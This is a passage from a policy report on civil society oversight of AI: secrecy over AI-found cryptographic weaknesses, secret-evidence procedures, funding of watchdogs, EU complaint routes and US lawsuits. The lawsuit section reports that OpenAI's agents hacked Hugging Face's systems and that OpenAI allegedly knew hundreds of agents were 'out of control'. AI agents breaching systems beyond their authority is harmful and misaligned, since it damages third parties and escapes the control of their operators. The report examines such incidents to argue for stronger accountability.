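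The question about surveillance matters because the NSA has an interest both in fixing security flaws and in exploiting them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but only government agencies take part. There is no public evidence that the NSA delayed anything in this case, but it helped decide what the public would hear and might have benefited from delay.

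Anthropic handled a separate set of findings more openly. On 16 November, it gave several outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Two weeks later, it published the results. The cryptographers, who had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published an independent assessment, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to work against the standards in use, and advised everyone to continue moving to them.

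It is easier to be open about an attack that nobody can carry out. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that affected no systems in use. But experts could also review dangerous findings and publish only their opinion of the severity. Some findings are harder to review than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete break by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Checking a claim that an attack is somewhat faster than before often requires human experts.

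CIRG would need clearer rules to take on this role. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and at its launch its website did not explain how it chooses incidents, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

The US government may soon restrict outsiders further. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI work on cryptography, and that the NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. The rules could also limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses in algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Independent cryptographers could then lose access to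 the companies' findings and to one of the best tools for checking them.

### How courts handle secret evidence

Judges have long had to decide cases in which one side cannot safely see all the evidence. The simplest remedy is to give the excluded party a summary, often called a gist, that conveys the substance of the evidence without revealing its source or details.

In commercial cases, courts often set up a confidentiality ring, which lets named lawyers and experts read confidential documents if they promise to use them only for the case and not to show them to their own client. In a dispute with Foundem, a British price comparison site, Google relied on confidential documents about its search algorithms but did not want Foundem's expert to read them. In 2020, the High Court in London made Google choose between letting the expert into the ring and no longer relying on the documents. The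 same rule would work well in AI oversight. A developer that cites a secret test to show that its model is safe would have to let a qualified critic read the test or stop citing it.

In national security cases, a court may withhold evidence even from the person whose case it is hearing. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person in closed hearings. The European Court of Human Rights examined this system in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain had detained foreign nationals without charge because it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them. They could appeal to a special tribunal, which heard part of the evidence in their absence.

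The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may keep some evidence against a detainee secret, but the state must disclose as much as it safely can and compensate for what it withholds, so that the detainee can still challenge the allegations effectively. A special advocate can help with this only if the detainee knows enough to give useful instructions. For example, if the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him. The procedure is unfair if he hears only general assertions and the tribunal relies on secret evidence "solely or to a decisive degree".

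The court applied this test to nine of the men. It found no breach for five, who had received detailed allegations, such as of meetings with named suspects on particular dates. It found a breach for the other four. Two of those four knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence about the money, but the evidence linking it to terrorism was secret.

A developer's safety claims can also be too general for a critic to answer, as in "The model passed our tests for biological risk." Suppose the developer wrote instead that the model, with its safeguards on, had refused 490 of 500 English-language requests for help with a pathogen. A critic could then ask about other languages, the ten requests the model answered, and what happens with the safeguards off, without the developer having to publish any of the requests.

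Even with a good summary, special advocates have serious weaknesses. Once they have read the secret evidence, they cannot discuss the case with the person they represent unless the tribunal allows it, and asking for permission can reveal their tactics to the government. They have struggled to find independent experts who are allowed to see the material. A government law officer appoints them, although the government is their opponent. Ian Macdonald, a senior barrister, resigned as a special advocate in 2004 because he thought the role gave false legitimacy to indefinite detention. In 2011, most of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

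The Strasbourg court also requires less when less is at stake. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), a defence ministry official lost his security clearance, and then his job, over evidence he never saw, even in summary. The court found no breach, by ten votes to seven, partly because Czech judges had been able to read the whole file. A campaign group that wants an AI company's test results is not facing prison, so it could not expect a court to give it what the detainees got. Legislators would have to decide to apply the stricter test to AI, and they would have a good reason to do so where people's safety depends on the withheld information, as it may for dissidents who relied on weak encryption.

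### Designs for AI

Legislators could adapt these methods for AI oversight. Each design needs a decision-maker other than the party that wants secrecy, or at least a way to challenge that party's decision.

| Design | Who would decide | How to challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers | A regulator, using published criteria | A rejected applicant gets written reasons and can appeal to a court |
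| Secure reading room | The regulator decides which documents go in and what notes may leave | A reader or the developer can ask a judge to change the terms |
| Cleared civil society reviewers | Civil society nominates them, a security agency vets them, and an independent commission appoints them | A nominee who fails vetting can appeal to a judge who sees the agency's reasons |
| Published reasons for redaction | The developer or agency that makes the cut | Anyone can ask for an independent review |
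| Independent review of redactions | A tribunal that reads the full text and can order its release | Either side can appeal, and the text stays sealed until the appeal ends |

The Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers study large platforms, and they are best suited to questions that need a lot of data. A reading room is better for material that is too valuable to copy. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. If this was safe enough for opponents in a lawsuit, it should probably be safe enough for vetted researchers.

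Cleared reviewers would handle the most dangerous material, such as the December findings. America's secret surveillance court already has a similar arrangement. Since 2015, the law has required it to keep a list of people eligible for security clearance whom it can appoint to argue for privacy and civil liberties, particularly when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The court chooses them, so the intelligence agencies cannot pick who argues against them. But an agency could still block a critic by refusing her clearance, so nominees need to be able to appeal.

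California already requires developers to include notes on the material they cut. These notes would be more useful if they also gave the length of each cut, a one-sentence summary and a date for reconsidering it. For example, a developer might write, "Two pages on weaknesses in our monitoring, withheld until we fix them, review due in March."

Somebody also has to check that the notes are true. A tribunal could do this by reading a random sample of the cuts. Suppose a developer makes 200 cuts in a year, and the tribunal picks 30 at random and finds all of them justified. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% (3/30) of the year's cuts are unjustified. If it finds several unjustified cuts, it can read the rest at the developer's expense. Such checks seem worthwhile, judging by the record of the American panel that hears appeals against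 refusals to declassify documents. The panel has released more material in most of the cases it decided, even though its members are officials from several agencies, who might be expected to favour secrecy.

### Would vetted critics become insiders?

Critics of vetting argue that it would create a small group of insiders who depend on the people they are supposed to check. An insider who hopes to be invited back may soften her criticism, and the developer can point to her involvement as proof of openness. If she is silent, other campaigners cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or she is not allowed to speak. Soghoian describes a similar situation in December. As he understands it, those who know the details had to promise secrecy, and if they go public they risk losing access to information about the most significant event in their field.

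This is a strong objection to letting developers or security agencies control access. It is weaker where an independent body appoints reviewers for a single fixed term and nobody can remove them for criticism. Reviewers should also have the right to publish their disagreement in general terms. For example, a reviewer of the December findings could say that she had read the file and did not accept the reasons for withholding the algorithms' names, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

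Some dependence would remain, because a reviewer who has promised secrecy cannot explain everything to the people who nominated her. The rule in *A. and Others* limits this dependence. If the public gets a specific summary first, outsiders can tell the reviewer what to look for, just as a detainee with an alibi can instruct his advocate. They can also judge whether she looked for it. Without such a summary, civil society groups would have good reason to refuse to nominate anyone.

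Reviewers should also be free to resign and say why, as far as secrecy allows. Macdonald could not reveal the secret evidence, but the public learned from his resignation that an experienced barrister who had worked inside the system no longer wanted his name associated with it.

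## Who pays for independent oversight?

A reviewer can afford to resign in protest only if she has another income. A campaign group that wins access to a developer's test results also needs money to pay someone who can interpret them.

### What the work costs

Much of the cost of independent oversight is people's time. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) itemises an example from outside AI. The commission, which regulates the state's utilities, agreed to cover costs of $289,380 for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group that had opposed a request from the power company PG&E. The money paid for almost 490 hours of work, with TURN's lawyers costing between $555 and $805 an hour and an outside expert $750. Nearly a fifth of the time went on discovery, the exchange of documents and information between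 the parties.

AI oversight needs lawyers like these, as well as computing power or paid access to models. It also needs engineers, whom developers can pay far more than a charity can. Committee work is easy to leave out of a budget, but a staff member who spends one day a week on a standards committee costs her group a fifth of her salary, plus travel. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027, according to the human rights group ICAAD. A small group from Africa or Asia would need two long-haul trips within a year to attend both.

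No watchdog has a budget close to a developer's. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public testers, had about £66 million a year at the time, so that round could have paid for it for more than 400 years. One large environmental network in Brussels had an income of €4.9 million in 2025, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *Our funding*. Meta spent about that much on lobbying in Washington in one quarter of 2026.

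Checking a claim about a model usually costs far less than building the model, so watchdogs don't need to match these sums. But a group with no engineer and no lawyer is at a substantial disadvantage.

### Can only the rich check the labs?

Kevin Frazier calls the danger "tokenocracy", after tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) is about ordinary people. It imagines a taqueria owner whose landlord and insurer both use AI against her, while her free chatbot cuts out after five exchanges. Six days later, on a panel reported by Broadband Breakfast, Frazier applied the word to oversight. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, whose outside investigation relied on $400,000 in credits from OpenAI.

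Other checks are much cheaper. The table assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Task | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot to rate 10,000 CVs, at 2,000 tokens each | 20 million | $200 |
| Send a chatbot a million messages of the kind people in distress write, at 1,000 tokens each with the reply | 1 billion | $10,000 |
| Use as many tokens as the Hugging Face investigators' credits would buy | 40 billion | $400,000 |

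A small charity could pay for the CV test out of petty cash. The million messages would cost about as much as 13 hours of work by TURN's outside expert, though someone would also have to judge the replies. For tests like these, salaries are a bigger obstacle than the price of tokens.

Some of the worst failures of automated government took hardly any computing to expose. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which produced false debts for those with irregular work. According to ICAAD, the scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. It ended after Victoria Legal Aid took it to court. ICAAD counts this as a success for civil society, but Victoria Legal Aid is a public body funded mainly by government, so the case is also a good reason to fund independent lawyers publicly.

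Frazier's warning is right about research that involves training or modifying large models. It is also right about AI agents, because investigators need a model's help to get through the agents' long transcripts, and the cost grows with the length of the agents' work. As developers sell more agents, a larger share of oversight will probably be expensive.

### Public computers and company credits

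Governments have set up schemes to provide computing power to people who can't afford their own. The US government launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and American non-profits, as well as universities, could apply. Europe's AI Factories, built around publicly funded supercomputers, give priority to start-ups and small businesses. Britain also has a national AI Research Resource.

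These schemes mostly supply chips, which let a group run a model whose weights are public. They are little help with closed models, including the leading American ones, which run only on their developers' servers. To test a closed model, a group has to buy queries from the developer or ask for free ones. Applicants for supercomputer time also have to describe a technical project and carry it out, so most rights groups would need a university partner.

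Company credits are easier to use. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits. At the price assumed above, that would cover five runs of the test with CVs or a tenth of the test with distressed users, so a rights group with one technically skilled person could do useful work on credits. But the company chooses who gets them and its terms of use still apply, so a group that plans to embarrass the company may prefer to pay for its own access.

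Frazier wants Congress to set up an AI Access Fund, which would buy tokens in bulk and give every American a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. He designed it for people such as a taqueria owner, and one person's allowance would pay for little of a watchdog's testing. But letting users choose the provider would be valuable in oversight. If a public fund gave watchdogs vouchers that every large developer had to accept, no developer could decide which critics could afford to test its models.

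### Five sources of money

| Source | Who controls the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Foundations and wealthy donors | Priorities change, and some donors' fortunes depend on AI |
| Company grants and credits | The company under scrutiny | It can favour friendly critics |
| Public grants | Ministries and agencies | A new government can end them |
| A levy on developers | Whoever the law puts in charge of the fund | Developers may bargain over the terms |
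| Intervenor compensation | A regulator, usually after the case | Groups often have to pay first and wait |

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. The money also has to cover education, culture and work, so only part of it will pay for oversight. In the same month, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its wealth depends on a company that its grantees may need to criticise.

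Other funding disappeared when the United States ended much of its foreign assistance in 2025. The gay and transgender rights network ILGA-Europe lost money it had counted on, and its board approved a restructuring that March, according to its *Treasurer's Report 2025*. In its annual report for 2025, WWF EU accuses the far right of trying to remove civil society from the next EU budget. WWF has an interest in that budget, but civil society does depend on it. Neither organisation works mainly on AI, but equality groups like ILGA-Europe are the most likely to notice when an AI system discriminates against their members.

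Public grants for AI go largely to work other than independent oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grant funding. In March 2025, the UK government launched a £5 million fund under the institute for research on security threats, such as misuse of AI and failures in critical systems. A group that studies biased hiring tools would struggle to qualify.

A levy would raise money from the companies without letting them choose who gets it. Frazier suggests a charge on the revenue of large model providers as one way to finance his fund, and on the same panel Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School proposed a token tax. The EU already charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, which would be a serious defect in an industry where companies can grow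 for years without making a profit. A 0.1% charge on $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $50 million a year, whether or not the companies were profitable.

A regulator can come to depend on the companies that pay it. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) gives the example of American drug companies, whose fees pay for a large part of the government's reviews of new drugs. Approvals became faster, but more drugs later came off the market for safety reasons. This is only a correlation, and faster reviews also help patients. But the fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal, which gives the companies leverage. A levy on AI developers would be safer if it had no expiry date and the companies paying it had no say in how the money was spent.

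Michigan does something similar for utilities (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, *Powering Participation*, 2026). The companies pay into a fund based on their revenue, and a five-member board gives up to $2.1 million a year to non-profits and local governments that argue for residential customers. Board members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to a group seeking a grant.

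### How California pays a utility's critics

Intervenor compensation reimburses groups for taking part in a regulator's formal cases. California has the largest scheme in the United States. Its regulator had earlier considered letting campaigners enclose appeals for donations with utility bills, but in 1986 the Supreme Court found that this could violate a utility's right to free speech.

The scheme is for people and groups that represent households or small businesses. FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* requires that they make a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision and that taking part unpaid would impose "a significant financial hardship". A group can meet the hardship test by showing that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part. This is sensible, because a household that might save $50 a year will not hire a lawyer at $600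 an hour, even if a million other households would save as much.

A group seeking payment normally has to announce this within 30 days of the first procedural meeting and file its claim within 60 days of the final decision, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Program*. In the claim, the group lists every hour worked and identifies which part of the decision each argument influenced. An administrative law judge then checks the contribution, the hours and the hourly rates, and can cut hours that duplicated someone else's work. Utility customers ultimately pay the compensation through their bills.

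In the case that earned TURN its $289,380, PG&E asked to raise its spending limits for connecting new customers by more than $3 billion over two years. TURN argued that projects with applications completed after 1 August 2026 could not be finished that year and should not count. The commission agreed, which removed 4,660 projects and $510 million. It also adopted TURN's lower growth forecast, and allowed an increase of just under $1.5 billion. It disagreed with TURN on whether PG&E had offered enough new evidence, but still gave TURN credit for improving the record on that point.

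By TURN's own estimate, the limits fell by more than $1.7 billion, almost 6,000 times what its work cost. That ratio overstates the return because the state's consumer office also argued for lower limits, and PG&E might never have spent up to them. Adding up Michigan's reported savings counts $124 million twice, because the state's board credits two groups with the same saving in one case.

The sums are large by civil society standards. The California State Auditor's 2013 report, *California Public Utilities Commission*, found that groups had received $25.5 million over five years. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) alone received $24.8 million of the $26.4 million it requested between 2020 and early 2024, according to an Orange County Register article excerpted by TURN. Its 12 lawyers and five policy analysts typically worked on about 100 cases a year.

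### Late payments and familiar faces

The California Public Utilities Commission should decide each compensation claim within 75 days, but it missed that deadline for 94% of the claims in the 2013 audit. TURN waited 195 days for its $289,380 in compensation. The commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) listed 136 undecided claims on 3 August 2026, together worth nearly $20 million. The oldest dated from January 2023.

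One organisation told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits about 30 months on average between the opening of a case and payment. Groups without savings have to borrow, often at 9 or 10%, and the interest the commission pays on late awards covers only a fraction of the interest on those loans. Claimants also complained that judges approved different rates for the same lawyer. The report's publisher, the Environmental Defense Fund, had nine claims on the August list, but the official figures support its criticism of the delays.

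Slow payment favours groups that are already established. TURN accounted for about two-fifths of the money on the August list. Money is even more concentrated in California's separate scheme for insurance cases, where the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog received $1.4 million in 2025, nearly all of that year's awards, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to spread the money more widely.

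Utilities have complained for years that groups abuse the scheme and receive too much, according to Broder's *Auditor gives high marks to PUC consumer support program*. The auditor found that the awards were generally lawful. An article on Consumer Watchdog's website reports the opposite complaint, that the money goes to groups that seek consensus with utilities rather than resist them outright.

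The second complaint is harder to dismiss because the audit found that some groups got 90 to 100% of their revenue from compensation, which gives them a strong reason to make arguments the commission is likely to accept. Illinois strengthened this incentive by paying only groups whose recommendations its regulator adopted. Few groups applied, and people Westbrook and colleagues interviewed thought the rule discouraged new ideas. In 2026, Illinois began paying any eligible group unless the regulator finds its participation "immaterial".

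AI regulators could copy the scheme, with advance grants for groups that can't wait to be paid. But groups need a case to intervene in, and the AI Office gives civil society no formal role in its investigations of developers, so lawmakers would first have to create one. Until then, grants like Michigan's would be more useful, because they could also pay for testing a model before any dispute begins.

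### A counterweight to the banks

Finance Watch is the closest example of a watchdog that lawmakers requested for themselves. *Partners in advocacy for financial reforms* (Kastner, 2016) recounts that in June 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament from five of its seven political groups signed a petition for a new organisation to counter the financial industry's lobbying. They were rewriting financial law after the 2008 crisis and heard mostly from the industry. In its *Case for support* (2012), Finance Watch promised politicians the views of finance experts who shared their values.

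Finance Watch began work in 2011. Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, told DW that it was probably the first cross-party campaign group founded by members of a parliament. openDemocracy reported that it would accept public and private donations but no money from banks or other financial firms. A later profile, *Finance Watch* (2018), lists EU project funding and foundation grants as its main income.

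Kastner found signs that Finance Watch had influence. Pervenche Berès, who steered a law on retail investment products through the parliament, adopted all of its recommendations. Consumer groups told Kastner that after the crisis they had easier access to the parliament than the banks did. But a recommendation that one legislator adopts can still be dropped before a law is final, and it is hard to separate Finance Watch's influence from the effect of public anger at the banks.

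That anger did not last. In a 2011 poll, 81% of Europeans supported a tax on financial transactions. By 2013, the press was losing interest and the talks had moved to a technical working party, where the industry had more chances to win exemptions and delays. Kastner concludes that the banks had suffered a temporary setback. An AI watchdog would face the same problem after a scandal, so it would need enough money to keep experts on staff after public attention fades, while officials write the technical rules.

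### What funders get for their money

Funders can influence a group without telling it what to say. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues' *Hall of Mirrors* (2021) compared American companies' charitable grants with comments on proposed federal rules. Non-profits were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after the company had given them money, and their comments were more like the company's. The study could not fully tell whether the grants changed anyone's mind or went to groups that already agreed. In either case, the regulator receives another comment that supports the company's position, and may not know that the company funded the group that wrote it.

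Research on medicine supports the same conclusion. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with company sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. Neither work covers AI, but AI developers have at least as much reason to want favourable reviews. Governments and foundations also have interests, and a group that depends on a ministry's grants may hesitate to criticise police use of AI.

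Several rules would reduce the influence of any one funder:

- The group publishes every large grant, including free credits, with its conditions.
- No funder provides more than a fixed share of its income, such as 20%.
- Grants last several years, and the funder cannot end them because it dislikes a finding.
- The funder has no right to approve or delay publication.
- A company's money goes into a common fund, and people with no ties to the company decide who receives it.

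The 20% limit would be hard on new groups, which often start with a single donor, so it should apply only after a few years. A group within the limit could lose any one funder and still keep most of its staff.

The common fund would be the most useful change for credits. OpenAI could have put $400,000 in credits into a university-managed pool, and the Hugging Face investigators could have applied to the university for them. They would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read its records, but would not have had to ask it for funding.

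## How can civil society make a company or regulator answer?

A company or regulator can ignore even a group with money, engineers and good evidence. By early 2017, journalists and welfare groups in Australia had publicised the flaw in Robodebt, but the government kept demanding money for more than two years. In November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid had sued, it finally conceded that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful.

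Victoria Legal Aid could sue because it had a client with a debt. A group that suspects a developer of skipping safety tests usually has no such client, so it can get an answer only if the law lets it complain or sue in its own name.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain under Article 85. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that the complainant needs no special interest, so a campaign group can complain even if it has suffered no harm. Most complaints go to a national market surveillance authority. But under the July 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026), the AI Office handles most products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms.

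The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out developers' duties for general-purpose models. A group can complain that ChatGPT manipulates vulnerable users, but not that OpenAI failed to test the underlying model or report an incident. It can't take those complaints to a national authority either, because only the Commission enforces these duties (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026).

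| Route | Who can use it | What they get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about an AI product (Article 85) | Anyone | The authority must take it into account |
| Complaint about a general-purpose model (Article 89) | Those who build products on a model | A hearing before the Commission closes any formal proceedings that the complaint led to |
| Alert about a general-purpose model (Article 90) | The scientific panel, by majority vote | A decision within two weeks on whether to act |
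| Request to investigate a product that the AI Office supervises (Article 75) | National market surveillance authorities | Within four months, a promise to act or reasons for not acting |
| Complaint under data protection law | The person affected, or a non-profit acting for her | A decision she can challenge in court |

Civil society has no right to trigger action on a model, but it has some indirect routes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets three members of the scientific panel ask for a hearing with outside groups, who might persuade the panel to send an alert. A group could also release a free advice chatbot built on a developer's model. Because the AI Act counts someone who gives away an AI product as a provider, the group might then qualify to complain under Article 89. It would also take on a provider's legal duties, which is a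 heavy burden to accept just to be able to complain.

Businesses that build on a model may be reluctant to use Article 89 themselves. They have to give their names, and the developer can read the file to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A start-up that depends on one developer's model could lose a lot by complaining. Staff and others with a professional connection to a developer can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

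Civil society groups can complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, criticise the article because it requires neither a response nor an investigation and provides no court review. How complaints are handled depends on national procedures, so the Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, expects protection to be uneven. A group might do better to persuade its national authority to send the AI Office a request, because the authority would at least get reasons.

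Developers have much stronger procedural rights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer facing a fine gets access to the file and at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read confidential documents if they promise not to share them. These rights are fair to a company that could lose 3% of its turnover. The Commission therefore already has a procedure similar to the confidentiality ring in the Foundem case, and it could admit a complainant's experts if lawmakers gave complainants a right to be heard.

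### What data protection law adds

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that a person who is dissatisfied with a data protection authority's decision can go to court. In 2013, Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States. The regulator declined to investigate, so Schrems took it to court, and in 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers.

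*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that the first draft of the AI Act gave people no right to complain, so regulators who failed to enforce it would face no pressure from the public. Lawmakers added a right to complain in Article 85, but no appeal like the one Schrems used. They reasoned in the European Commission's *Recital 170* that existing law already gave people effective remedies.

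Existing law offers little to a group that wants to challenge the AI Office. The group can ask the European Ombudsman to review how the office handled a complaint, but the Ombudsman cannot overturn a decision. The EU's courts can overturn one, but a group normally has to show that the decision affects it individually, which a group that speaks for the general public can almost never do.

### Suing for many people at once

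Consumer groups can also sue the company without going through the AI Office. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, a group approved by a member state can go to court on behalf of consumers when a company breaks the AI Act or another law the directive covers. The group can ask for compensation or for an order to stop the practice. To get an order, it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. If the group has provided all the evidence it reasonably can, the court can order the company to disclose more.

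The list covers the whole AI Act, so a consumer group could in principle sue a developer over its duties for general-purpose models, which the complaints tool excludes. The group would have to persuade a court that skipping a safety test harmed or might harm consumers.

Representative actions are also expensive, and Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the directive lets each country decide how to reduce the costs. The actions protect only consumers. An older worker whom a hiring tool rejects would probably not count as a consumer, so an equality group would have to rely on discrimination law.

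### When an AI product injures someone

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. The 1985 directive it replaces required them to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Member states must put the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

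The new directive settles that software is a product, including AI. If the injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose,
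- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The court must also presume that a proven defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

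Suppose Ana uses a medication app that tells her to take twice the right dose of a blood thinner, and she spends a week in hospital. She has a screenshot and her medical records. She doesn't know that the company had switched to a new AI model a week earlier, or that its tests had found dosing errors. If she sues and wins, she gets €30,000. If she loses, she pays €20,000 to cover both sides' legal costs. Suing is therefore worthwhile on average only if her chance of winning is above 40%. The percentages below are invented.

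| What Ana has to establish | Chance under the old rules | Chance under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The app is a product | 70%, because the law is unclear | 100% |
| The app was defective | 50%, with only a screenshot | 80%, with the company's test results or a presumption |
| The defect caused her injury | 70% | 85%, because an overdose is typical of a dosing error |
| All three | 24.5% | 68% |

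Under the old rules, Ana would lose €7,750 on average if she sued, so a sensible lawyer would advise against it. Under the new rules, she would gain €14,000 on average. Most of the improvement comes from the second and third rows, where the company has the information and Ana doesn't. She might also be able to sue the developer of the model, because the directive can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable too.

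But the directive would not help Ana decide whether to sue, because the court can order disclosure only after she has started the case. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier fear that people will never sue, or will accept a poor settlement without seeing the evidence. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk system before suing.

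The new rules also cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data files. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But an older applicant must first obtain those facts, and a rejection email won't contain them.

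### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

American groups have gone directly to court. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

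LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, taking data and introducing harmful code. OpenAI might reply that its agents acted on their own. To block that defense, LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains.

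That law may help LASST less than it seems to. It applies to harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. It also removes only a defence, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence of what it knew, and LASST could demand them through discovery if the case gets far enough.

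The plaintiffs in the other suit want far more. On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and executives' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

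The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), their complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

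The first dispute will probably be over standing. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice, but diverted staff time can count as such a loss. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy. Public Citizen could make the same argument about staff it has diverted to AI, but hours spent preparing the lawsuit don't count. LASST may also need this argument, because the computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of a hacked system sue, and LASST is neither.

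Getting a case heard in federal court is harder. Midpage's case summary *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an AI safety advocate in Hawaii who asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The judge found that the advocate lacked standing but allowed him to amend and refile most of his claims.

Even if the November plaintiffs have standing, they have to persuade a judge to halt an industry that no statute prohibits. California's courts can decline a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them decide complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or regulators, and this suit seems to be a clear example. LASST's suit seems more likely to succeed because it concerns one incident and a law that plainly bans hacking. The November suit might still produce useful documents, but a bad defeat could set a precedent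 that makes the next group's case harder.

### The Aarhus Convention

Environmental law has given civil society stronger rights for decades. In 1998, European governments adopted the Aarhus Convention, named after a Danish city, and it now has almost 50 parties, including the EU. It combines three rights:

- **Information.** Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and should normally get it within a month. The authority can withhold trade secrets, but it can't use commercial secrecy to hide information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment.
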